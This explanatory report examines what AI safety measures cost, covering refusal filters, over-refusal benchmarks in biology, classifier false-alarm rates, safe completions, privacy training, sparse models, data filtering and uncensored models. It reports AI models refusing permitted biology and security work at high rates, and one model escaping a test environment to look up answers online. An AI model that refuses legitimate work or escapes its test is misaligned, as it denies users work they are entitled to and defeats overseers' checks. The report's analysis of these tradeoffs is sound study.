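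Buyers value refusals differently. A user whose request is declined usually gets nothing, while a company that offers a chatbot to the public wants to avoid a scandal. Habryka thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots had been stopping them from making controversial remarks. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies, and he took this as evidence that a chatbot trained without RLHF was not commercially viable. Nobody in the discussion knew for certain how Microsoft had trained it, and others blamed poor training data. One commenter plausibly suggested that RLHF may improve good responses only modestly and do more to prevent bad ones, and that bad responses are what companies worry about when they decide whether to release a product.

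*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* offers a practical way to distinguish alignment from product quality. It counts a measure as a tax if a company expects it to help align transformative AI but to reduce profits over the next three to 12 months. Profitable measures are windfalls. A company can easily recover the cost of preventing a chatbot from insulting customers within a year, but probably not the cost of preventing it from helping one user in ten million build a weapon, because the attack may never happen and most of its victims would not be customers.

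## What does refusing harmful requests cost users with legitimate ones?

Refusing harmful requests has little effect on most users, because few of them ask for anything that resembles one. It hinders biologists, chemists and security researchers much more. Researchers tested 19 models on biology in May 2026, and three refused most of the harmless requests. A month later, Anthropic released a model that at first blocked almost every biology question.

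### Why models learn to refuse too much

Bai and colleagues ran into over-refusal early in their work on RLHF. Many of their models gave the same exaggerated response to every remotely sensitive question, and recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

The researchers thought this happened because refusing is easier to learn than helping, so the early models had learned harmlessness too thoroughly and helpfulness not thoroughly enough. A model can score well on harmful prompts just by recognising them and writing something like "I can't answer that", but no stock reply works for people who want help with a tax form or a bug in their code.

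The training data made this worse. Crowdworkers had marked the more harmful responses, so the models learned what to avoid but had no examples of a very good reply. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. They partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help.

Larger reward models showed less conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, and were less sensitive to the mix of helpful and harmless examples in their training data. Bai and colleagues suggested that a reward model first identifies the kind of request and then scores the response accordingly, and that larger models are better at telling the kinds apart.

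If so, some over-refusals are simply errors, and better models should make fewer of them. But some requests are ambiguous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the toxic parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. A poisoner could ask how to isolate those parts in the same words as a drug researcher, and even a more capable model can't tell the two people apart from their words alone.

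### How researchers count refusals

XSTest, from 2023, was the first test devoted to over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe, such as how to "kill" a computer process. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 prompts, and found that the safer of the 32 models it tested also tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on protein design, using 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in a set ask for the same kind of work on different targets. The first target is a harmless human protein, the second usually comes from a dangerous microbe such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the third is a toxin or comes from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. Each model received each prompt five times, and other AI models classified the responses.

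They also wrote 15 plainly harmful prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. The table shows how often seven of the models refused.

| Model (developer) | Harmless human proteins | Toxins and controlled organisms | Plainly harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
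| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Across the 141 protein-design prompts, the models refused 30% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 0.1% to 94.6%. On the harmless third of the prompts, the average was about 20%, but six models refused at least 32% of the time and the other thirteen refused 6% or less.

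Grok 4.20 refused every plainly harmful prompt and only 3% of the harmless ones, so a model can refuse open requests for help with a weapon without refusing most biologists' legitimate requests. The test provides less evidence about disguised harmful requests. A developer that expects people to hide their intentions may have its model refuse anything close to a harmful request, and Weidener and colleagues did not measure what that caution achieves.

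Weidener and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that version 4.6 had usually answered, and 21 of them concerned harmless human proteins. They called the change a regression. Version 4.6 already refused all requests about the most dangerous targets, so version 4.7 could not improve on those.

Every refusal in the toxin group counted as correct, which is debatable. These prompts describe research, and a protein that binds tightly to a toxin could lead to an antidote. Some of these refusals probably harmed legitimate work, so the figures for harmless proteins may understate the total harm.

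Refusals also varied with the task. Averaged over four Claude models, Anthropic's service refused 10% of requests to predict the structure of a harmless human protein and 84% of requests to design a harmless human enzyme. Nearly all of the refusals gave safety policy as the recorded reason. Weidener and colleagues took this uniformity as a sign of a separate filter with a few standard replies. If they are right, the results describe the whole service and not just the model's training.

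Refusal counts leave out partial answers, which made up another 16% of responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro fully answered just 16% of requests about toxins and controlled organisms, and left out something substantial on 64%. It looks permissive in the table because it refused only 17%. On harmless proteins, about 38% of all the models' responses were refusals or partial answers.

Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, found that refusal rates differed widely even between models from one company. They asked three Claude models to screen 844 protein sequences for hazards, a defensive task. Of these, 482 stood in for toxins and 362 were benign. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to judge 38% of the benign sequences, and Claude Opus 4.8 declined 7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none, but it also labeled every toxin stand-in as safe.

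Sonnet 5 refused to judge 83% of the toxins and Opus 4.8 refused 76%, but Opus 4.8 refused about a sixth as many benign sequences. For someone who wants the sequences screened, though, refusing to judge a toxin is also a failure. Counting those refusals, Sonnet 5 turned down 63% of a legitimate workload and Opus 4.8 turned down 46%.

### Why ordinary traffic looks so different

Developers report much lower rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says the model "rarely over-refused" benign requests about sensitive topics. The previous generation's system card also described over-refusal as very low on prompts about Anthropic's usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias.

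These statements are compatible with the biology results. Benchmarks such as RefusalBench consist of requests close to the boundary, while most people ask an assistant for things like cover letters or recipes. Suppose a model refuses 77% of legitimate protein-design requests and 0.1% of everything else. If one request in a thousand concerns protein design, its overall over-refusal rate is only about 0.18%.

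The system card's finding also leaves out requests that only Fable 5.1's filters would block, because Anthropic ran its standard refusal tests on Mythos 5.1. The two are the same model, but Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, has extra filters for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity.

Even without those filters, recent models still show the conflict that Bai and colleagues described. Mythos 5.1 seldom over-refused, but it gave undesirable responses to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests related to cybersecurity much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more benign ones.

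### What a filter costs

Filters are a useful case because developers can measure their effect by switching them on and off. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) added an input filter and an output filter to one of Anthropic's models. The input filter checks the user's message. The output filter checks the response as the model writes it. After each word fragment, it estimates how likely the full response is to be harmful and cuts the response off if the estimate passes a threshold. The researchers trained both filters on examples that another model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

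Anthropic's first version of the filters refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, its website for ordinary users, a rate the researchers called impractically high. For the next version, they greatly expanded the list of harmless subjects, adjusted the thresholds and built the filters from a smaller model. These filters, which covered chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's web summary of the study, describes the increase as statistically insignificant.

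The low figure was partly a design decision. Sharma and colleagues limited false alarms, including to an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on one collection of conversations, and then chose the thresholds that caught the most harmful requests within those limits. A developer can therefore adjust a filter's rate of over-refusal, but lowering it means missing more harmful requests. False alarms also rise when a filter covers more subjects. They reached about 1.74% of traffic when the researchers used their improved method on biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones.

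Chemists would notice the filters much more than other people. The table gives the filters' false alarm rate on four kinds of request and the chance that ten requests in a row would get through, assuming each request has the same independent chance of a false alarm.

| Type of request | False alarms | Chance that ten in a row get through |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 0.38% | 96% |
| Users' questions about chemistry | 3.4% | 71% |
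| Easier chemistry exam questions (MMLU) | 1.5% | 86% |
| Very hard chemistry exam questions (GPQA) | 26% | 5% |

The independence assumption is unrealistic, because a filter that blocks one question about a compound will probably block the next one too. But the second column shows why a refusal rate that hardly matters in conversation can ruin a long automated task. Weidener and colleagues point out that when an AI agent runs a chain of biology programs, a refusal at any step stops the whole chain.

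The false alarms on hard questions look more like errors than deliberate caution, because larger filters generally raised fewer of them while catching the same share of harmful requests. But larger filters also need more computation.

The more obvious drawback for Anthropic was that the filters increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In Leike's terms, this is a performance tax more than twice the 10% he thought might be prohibitive in a competitive market. In *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, Anthropic acknowledged that the extra computation made the models more expensive to use.

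In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham et al. later reduced the computation needed for filtering by a factor of 40 compared with their own baseline filter. They did this partly by using linear probes, very simple filters that read a model's internal activity instead of processing the text again. Their baseline was different from the 2025 filters, so dividing 23.7% by 40 doesn't give the new overhead. The new system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

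### A thousand harmful requests in a million

Even a very accurate filter will block mostly legitimate requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of every million requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of them and raises a false alarm on 0.4% of the rest. It then blocks

0.95 × 1,000 = 950 harmful requests

0.004 × 999,000 ≈ 4,000 legitimate requests

About 81% of the people the filter blocks have done nothing wrong, even though it classifies more than 99% of requests correctly. If its false alarm rate were reduced to 0.05%, about 500 of the roughly 1,450 requests it blocked would still be legitimate.

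For the rarest harms, the filter blocks many more legitimate requests for each harmful one it catches. If only ten requests in a million came from people trying to build a weapon, the original filter would catch nine or ten of them and still block about 4,000 legitimate requests. Society could still benefit greatly, because 4,000 annoyed users lose very little compared with the victims of one attack, but a company that counts only its own customers' satisfaction would be worse off.

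The 4,000 requests also probably come from fewer than 4,000 people. A filter for chemical weapons will repeatedly block the same chemists and may never block a novelist.

### Wider margins for more capable models

Anthropic gave up much more usefulness when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and the company judged that the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic therefore blocked almost all biology questions at launch, knowing that most of them were legitimate.

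A blocked user still got an answer, but from an older, less capable Claude model, so the loss was the difference in ability between the two models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that one outside tester, Artificial Analysis, saw Fable 5 fall back to the weaker model on about 8% of a broad set of tasks, mostly in science. Another, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

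Anthropic said that it could have waited for more precise filters, but that doing so would have delayed general access by weeks or months. In effect, it reduced the time-to-deployment tax for everyone by refusing more legitimate requests from biologists. This is a sensible tradeoff for a company with few customers in biology.

An August update reduced the fallbacks in biology by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing. Anthropic expected people to notice the change most when they asked about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology. The filters still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

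The cybersecurity filters had a similar margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked some requests it knew were probably benign, and had made this margin much larger than in any earlier release. A new filter added at the end of June raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic said it chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1, released in September, because the model was better at hacking than Fable 5. Improved filters produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but still more than with the less capable Opus 5.

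This complicates the encouraging trend that Bai and colleagues found. Larger models make fewer errors because they are better at recognising what a request is about. But a more capable model can also do more damage if it answers the wrong person, so its developer has a reason to refuse more ambiguous requests. In the most dangerous subjects, refusals can therefore hinder legitimate users more with each generation, even while the filters improve.

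Counting refusals misses some restrictions. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's statement that it had limited the model's effectiveness at developing frontier language models, such as building the systems used for pretraining. A researcher who made such a request could get an answer that was less helpful than the model was able to give.

### Answering part of the question

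OpenAI tried to reduce the cost of refusals with safe-completion training, which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI described the method that year in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Earlier safety training had taught models to judge the user's request and then either answer it fully or refuse. The new method judges the response. In simplified form, the model earns

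reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose somebody asks how to open a locked car, and the reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score. Full instructions for defeating the lock might score 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1.0, for a reward of 0.1. An explanation of how locksmiths open cars, with advice on finding one and proving ownership, might score 0.6 and 0.9, for a reward of 0.54. Training therefore pushes the model towards the third response, which doesn't depend on whether the person owns the car.

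Bai and colleagues wanted something close to this in 2022, but their data could teach a model only what to avoid. The method suits ambiguous requests particularly well, because many people with an innocent purpose need only a general explanation, while someone planning harm usually needs the details. OpenAI reported that the method made its models both safer and more helpful on such requests.

Safe completion helps experts less, since the details it leaves out may be the ones a virologist needs. It also turns some refusals into partial answers, so counting only refusals exaggerates the improvement. The problem remained in biology in May 2026, when GPT-5.5 refused 58% of the harmless requests in RefusalBench. On toxins and controlled organisms, it gave partial answers only 7% of the time and refused almost everything else. Weidener and colleagues tested OpenAI's whole service, so filters outside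 the model may have kept it from giving safe completions.

The most promising remedy for experts is to verify who they are. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, to vetted individuals and organisations, and runs a verification programme for life scientists. Verification addresses ambiguity directly by giving the developer information about a user that the request doesn't contain. Users then have to spend time applying, and the burden is probably greatest for students and independent researchers, who have no well-known institution to vouch for them.

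The remaining harm falls mainly on people who work on dangerous subjects for good reasons, and on patients who might have benefited from their research sooner. A developer loses some of these customers, including a few who leave for unrestricted models, but it keeps the customers who never notice a filter. A company that sells only drug-design software can't rely on such customers to offset its losses. It may reject a model because of a 77% refusal rate on harmless proteins, and a 0.05% rate on ordinary traffic would be almost irrelevant to that decision.

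## Which safety methods in machine learning have cost a lot, and were they used?

Image classifiers that resist tampering, language models that keep their training data private, and models whose workings people can read have all been expensive to build, and developers have made little use of them in large commercial models. This fits the forecast that expensive safety measures lose out to competition. But few customers have the problems that some of these methods solve, so developers might have ignored them even if they had cost much less. Removing dangerous material from training data costs far less, and rewarding correct reasoning steps has even improved performance, so these two methods help show how much cost affects adoption.

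### Image classifiers that resist tampering

Someone who changes every pixel of a photo by an amount too small to see can often make an image classifier give the wrong label with high confidence. The usual defence is adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to reduce its average error on the training images. Adversarial training reduces the error on the worst version of each image instead:

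min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, L measures the error, and δ is a change to the pixels, taken from a set Δ of very small changes. For each image, the training program searches for the change that most increases the error, then updates the parameters to reduce that error. If the search takes seven steps, each about as much work as an ordinary update, training needs roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

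*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple example to show that resisting attacks can also require giving up accuracy, however much data there is. A classifier can use one strong clue, which matches the correct label 95% of the time, and many weak ones. Averaging the weak clues gives the right label more than 99% of the time, but an attacker who shifts each of them slightly can reverse the average, leaving the classifier right less than 1% of the time. The strong clue survives such small changes, but relying on it alone lowers accuracy to 95%.

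They proved that if a classifier in this example is wrong on a share *d* of ordinary images, its accuracy under attack is at most

0.95 / (1 − 0.95) × d = 19 × d

A classifier with a 1% error rate on ordinary inputs can be right at most 19% of the time under attack. One that relies on a single strong clue has a 5% error rate on ordinary inputs but can be right 95% of the time under attack. Robustness therefore lowers ordinary accuracy by about four percentage points.

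In experiments on real images, adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered images when there were few training images and lowered it when there were many. Christiano's programme needs the effect on performance to get better as training data grows.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) later made the tradeoff easier to control. It separates a model's ordinary errors from the extra ones that arise because an image lies close to the boundary between two labels, and lets a developer choose how much weight to give each kind. The method won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions.

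The loss in accuracy has shrunk but not disappeared. In 2018, Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT trained a model this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories. The model was right on about 87% of ordinary photos, compared with 95% for a normally trained one, and on about 46% of photos under attack. By 2024, the best models on the public leaderboard RobustBench were right on about 94% of ordinary photos and 74% under attack, while the best ordinary classifiers exceeded 99% on ordinary photos.

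There is little public evidence that companies use adversarial training in commercial image classifiers. A five-point loss in accuracy might put some of them off, but many, such as those that make apps for sorting holiday photos, have no attacker to worry about. Someone trying to get a banned image past a filter can crop or rotate it, and training against tiny pixel changes may not help much with that. Chatbot users, by contrast, constantly attack the systems and publish the results. Developers do train chatbots against hostile prompts, as Anthropic did in 2022 with its crowdworkers' attempts to provoke harmful answers.

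### Models that keep their training data private

Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word, including personal details. Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one example, and S is any set of possible models, then

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

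A smaller ε means stronger privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter Google model with an ε of at most 2. Including one passage in the training data could therefore make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from an allowance, δ, of about one in nine billion. The guarantee applies to each 1,024-token passage separately, even if the passage is repeated, so it is weaker for a person whose details appear in many documents.

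To get this guarantee, developers clip and blur what the model learns from each example. An example's gradient is the direction in which changing the parameters would most improve the model's prediction of that example. The training program shortens any gradient above a fixed limit. If the limit is 1 and a gradient has length 10, the program divides it by ten. It then adds random noise to the total and averages over the *B* examples in the batch:

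g = (1 / B) × ( Σ clip(gᵢ) + noise )

Clipping limits how much any single example can contribute, and the noise hides what it does contribute, so both make learning less efficient. Developers can reduce the effect of the noise by using very large batches, and Google used about 518,000 passages in each. In 100,000 updates, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, which is roughly four times the size of the dataset and a very large amount for such a small model.

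The table compares VaultGemma's scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1B | Gemma 3, 1B | GPT-2, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues put private training roughly five years behind ordinary training. Part of the gap comes from VaultGemma's older Gemma recipe, which lacked later improvements that Gemma 3 benefited from. But the large loss on TriviaQA makes sense, because a model learns an obscure fact from very few documents and differential privacy limits what it can learn from any one of them.

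The lost knowledge also affects longer answers. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the share of models' factual claims that were correct. On artificial intelligence, VaultGemma averaged 43.2% and Gemma 3 1B averaged 51.9%. On science, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, close to GPT-2's 39.1%, while Gemma 3 1B averaged 50.4%.

Google's team tested VaultGemma and the ordinary Gemma models for memorisation. It took about a million samples of training text, gave each model the first 50 tokens of each sample and checked whether it continued with the next 50. VaultGemma never did, even approximately. Every ordinary Gemma model sometimes did, but newer ones did so less often because of changes in design and training. A developer can therefore reduce memorisation without differential privacy, but gets no guarantee.

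When Google released VaultGemma, mainly to encourage research, it was the largest open-weight model trained from the start with differential privacy. The method has been adopted more widely where the data are more sensitive. In 2023, Google reported that all the neural networks that predict the next word in Gboard, its phone keyboard, had differential privacy guarantees. The US Census Bureau, which federal law bars from publishing data that identify individuals, used differential privacy for the 2020 census, even though the noise it adds made figures for small areas less accurate and Alabama sued over its use.

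### Models that people can read

Ordinary language models are hard to understand partly because each artificial neuron connects to thousands of others and takes part in many unrelated computations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small OpenAI models in which most connections have a weight of zero. After each update, the training program keeps only the largest weights and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

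The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks in Python code, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed parts of the model to find the smallest circuit that still worked. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 nodes and nine connections. In it, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and a later part of the model copies that information to the end of the string.

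Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability, which is good evidence that the researchers had understood a real mechanism.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Chips are built to multiply full tables of numbers, so they gain little when scattered entries are zero. Training also leaves many neurons unused. If an ordinary model cost $100 million to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. Better engineering could reduce this, but Gao and colleagues thought such models "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".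 They had also not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

No plausible customer demand for readable models would justify that much extra computation. Sparse models have instead been useful in research. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) used them to test ways of explaining individual weights, and found that a large fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained. The OpenAI team trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with translations between the two, and could then change an ordinary model's behaviour by adjusting a readable part of the sparse one. They suggested limiting this to important subjects such as deception, which would require much less computation than explaining a whole model. Leike could imagine accepting a hundred times the normal cost for alignment research, so the lower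 end of the range might be acceptable there.

There is demand for much simpler models that people can read. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, which gives them a legal incentive to prefer scoring models they can explain. Using an interpretable model also sacrifices far less accuracy in lending, because a short formula often predicts who will repay a loan almost as well as a complicated one.

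### Removing dangerous material from training data

Developers can filter dangerous material out of a model's training data so that the model can't easily explain it. This is especially useful for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its refusals with a little extra training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons.

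The filter had two stages. A program searched each document for words from a list of technical terms and passed about 92% of the documents without further checks. A small language model then classified the rest as ones to keep or remove. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged in the first, including many harmless ones.

The small model used 0.83% as much computation as training. That probably understates the hardware needed, because the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 high-end graphics processors, or 2,880 processor-hours. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 processor-hours for a model of the same size. But a developer can filter a dataset once and use it for many models.

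Filtering should do well on Christiano's test of falling cost, because checking a document takes the same amount of computation whatever the size of the model trained on it, while training takes more as the model grows. If the same filter is good enough for a model 100 times larger, trained on the same text, the filter's share of the computation falls from 0.83% to about 0.008%.

The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. However, the models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. The method also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate.

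By August 2025, several frontier developers had said they filtered harmful content from their training data, but none had explained precisely what or how much they removed. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot gave much more specific information about its filtering for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed its models getting better at hacking as it scaled up the later stages of training. The company traced the improvement to security material in general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, and removed both.

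To test the effect, Moonshot gave two versions of K3.1 Pro the source code of real software with recently disclosed flaws, plus a short hint, and asked them to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version, trained without it, solved 81%. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so removing the material prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. One likely reason is that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on top of K3 and could not remove what K3 had already learned. Hacking also draws on general programming skill, which the company wanted to keep.

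K3.1 Pro seems to have stayed competitive at programming without the security material, though it might have scored slightly higher with it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. The 9.5-point drop in hacking was partly intended, but it is also a loss, since companies use such skills to find flaws in their own software.

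### Rewarding correct reasoning steps

In 2023, a method expected to improve safety also produced better results. Developers often train a second model, a verifier, to rate solutions to mathematics problems, and then keep the solution it rates highest. The cheap way to train the verifier is to reward it for predicting whether the final answer is right. But a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and the verifier then learns to rate that solution highly.

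In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues had people check every step of each solution, then trained a verifier on their labels. Suppose a solution has five steps, and the verifier gives four of them a 98% chance of being correct and the other a 10% chance. The solution's score is the product of these, about 9%, even if its final answer is right. The verifier improved performance by about 8%, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), but paying people to label the steps was expensive.

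Lightman and colleagues said process supervision had a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better. It rewards reasoning that people have endorsed and makes a model less likely to exploit flaws in the scoring. The researchers hoped the better performance would encourage adoption, but didn't know whether it would extend beyond mathematics.

Other researchers soon tried to avoid the expensive labels. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a verifier on final answers, then measures how its confidence changes from one step to the next. If confidence falls from 80% to 32%, a relative drop of 60%, the program marks that step as the first error. This is much cheaper, but it weakens the case for safety because the labels reflect which steps tend to lead to right answers rather than which steps a person would approve.

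The bonus did not guarantee adoption either. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 lists step-by-step rewards among the company's unsuccessful attempts. Its researchers found it hard to define a step outside well-structured problems, to judge whether a step was correct and to stop the model from exploiting the verifier. They rewarded final answers instead, which was simpler and worked very well.

### Price and adoption

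| Method | Measured price | Use outside research |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse models | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Probably none |
| Private training of language models | About five years of progress | Phone keyboards, but hardly any general models |
| Adversarial training of image classifiers | About five points of accuracy and several times the computation | Little public evidence |
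| Removing dangerous data | Under 1% of the computation, plus skill in the removed subject | Several frontier developers |
| Rewarding reasoning steps | Better results, but expensive labels | Mixed; DeepSeek tried it and gave it up |

Developers used the cheaper methods more than the expensive ones, but five hand-picked cases are weak evidence of a pattern. Cost alone is enough to explain how much a method was used only in the case of weight-sparse models. Adversarial training costs far less than private training of a language model, yet it has not clearly been used more. It also leaves about a quarter of attacked images misclassified, which gives buyers less reason to pay for it.

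Differential privacy is the most useful case for separating a safety method's drawbacks from the demand for it, because Google used it in its keyboard but not in its ordinary Gemma models. People type passwords and private messages into a keyboard, whereas Gemma learns mostly from web pages and other documents, so a leak from the keyboard would be much more embarrassing. The drawbacks are probably also smaller for the keyboard, since it only needs to guess the next word and can do without obscure facts.

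Suppose private training would cost a company $30 million a year in lost sales, and that without it there is a 2% chance each year of a leak costing $50 million. Private training then saves an expected $1 million a year, so the company won't use it. If a regulator would also fine the company $2 billion for a leak, the expected saving rises to $41 million and private training becomes worth its cost. Census law and the rules for American lenders work in roughly this way, making it worse to go without the method while leaving its cost unchanged.

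Moonshot came closest to voluntarily accepting a competitive disadvantage. It found that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the hacking tasks, which was less than Moonshot's model solved before the company removed the security material but more than it solved afterward. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would push the limits of hacking ability.

Moonshot had other reasons to be careful. British and American government institutes had tested its previous model's hacking skills in July, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In August, that model drew more scrutiny when it escaped a test environment to look up answers online. A week before the release, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi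 model* (2026). The proposal was only a draft, but Moonshot had good reason to take it seriously because it was about to publish a model worldwide.

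## Do people choose models without safeguards when they can?

Most people don't choose models without safeguards. More than a billion people use AI assistants, and all the leading ones refuse some requests. Only a minority of users seems to have left for less restricted models, mostly for fiction, sex or security work, whereas the forecast about competition implies that users would leave if safeguards were a serious burden. But a minority can do a lot of harm, and keeping the burden of safeguards on developers low does little to stop it.

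### Counting altered models

Some people alter open-weight models to refuse less, then share them under labels such as "uncensored". Most of this sharing happens on Hugging Face, a site for publishing models. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counted 8,608 repositories offering such models in September 2025, about 0.4% of the more than two million models on the site. The twenty altered models tested complied with an average of 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for unaltered ones.

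The altered models had about 43 million downloads in total. One ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38 million by itself.

The supply has grown since then. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 related repositories up to March 2026, but only 3,471 contained original altered models. Most of the others held copies compressed to run on ordinary computers. People published about 89 originals a month until late 2025 and about 338 a month after that, partly because making them had become easier. The number of models can therefore grow much faster than the number of users.

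Downloads are a poor measure of use because Hugging Face doesn't publish how many people made them. A company that starts 20 new cloud machines a day, each of which downloads the model, adds 7,300 downloads in a year. Someone who downloads the model once and uses it every evening adds one, and so does a firm that downloads it once and offers it to thousands of customers.

Estimates of total downloads also differ widely. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found 11,598 uncensored models with an average of 15,461 downloads each. That comes to about 179 million downloads, four times Sokhansanj's total, although Sokhansanj published later. Even if each download had come from a different person, that would be less than a fifth of the people who use AI assistants.

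Data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers can use hundreds of models, come closer to measuring use. Switching models there is easy, so a move away from restricted models should show up early. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) measured how much text each model handled. Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, handled about 70% on average in the year to November 2025. Open-weight models reached about a third by the end of that period, but when Sokhansanj checked in October, only one of OpenRouter's 529 models was uncensored. These figures exclude people who run altered models on their own computers.

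This evidence doesn't show that people like safeguards, because the models also differ in capability and convenience. The most common models altered to remove safeguards have only about 8 billion parameters, and users usually have to install them. Someone who stays with ChatGPT may just want a more capable model that works in a browser. Interconnects AI notes that many people still pay for the most intelligent model even though open models have improved. A fair test would offer people two equally capable and convenient assistants, one with safeguards and one without.

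### Commercial products with looser rules

xAI's Grok comes closest to providing that test. TechSpot, a technology news site, describes it as famous for its "Spicy" mode and less strict guardrails. But Grok is not unrestricted, and one version refused every plainly harmful request in the biology tests described earlier. It is also built into the social network X, so its popularity is weak evidence that people want fewer refusals.

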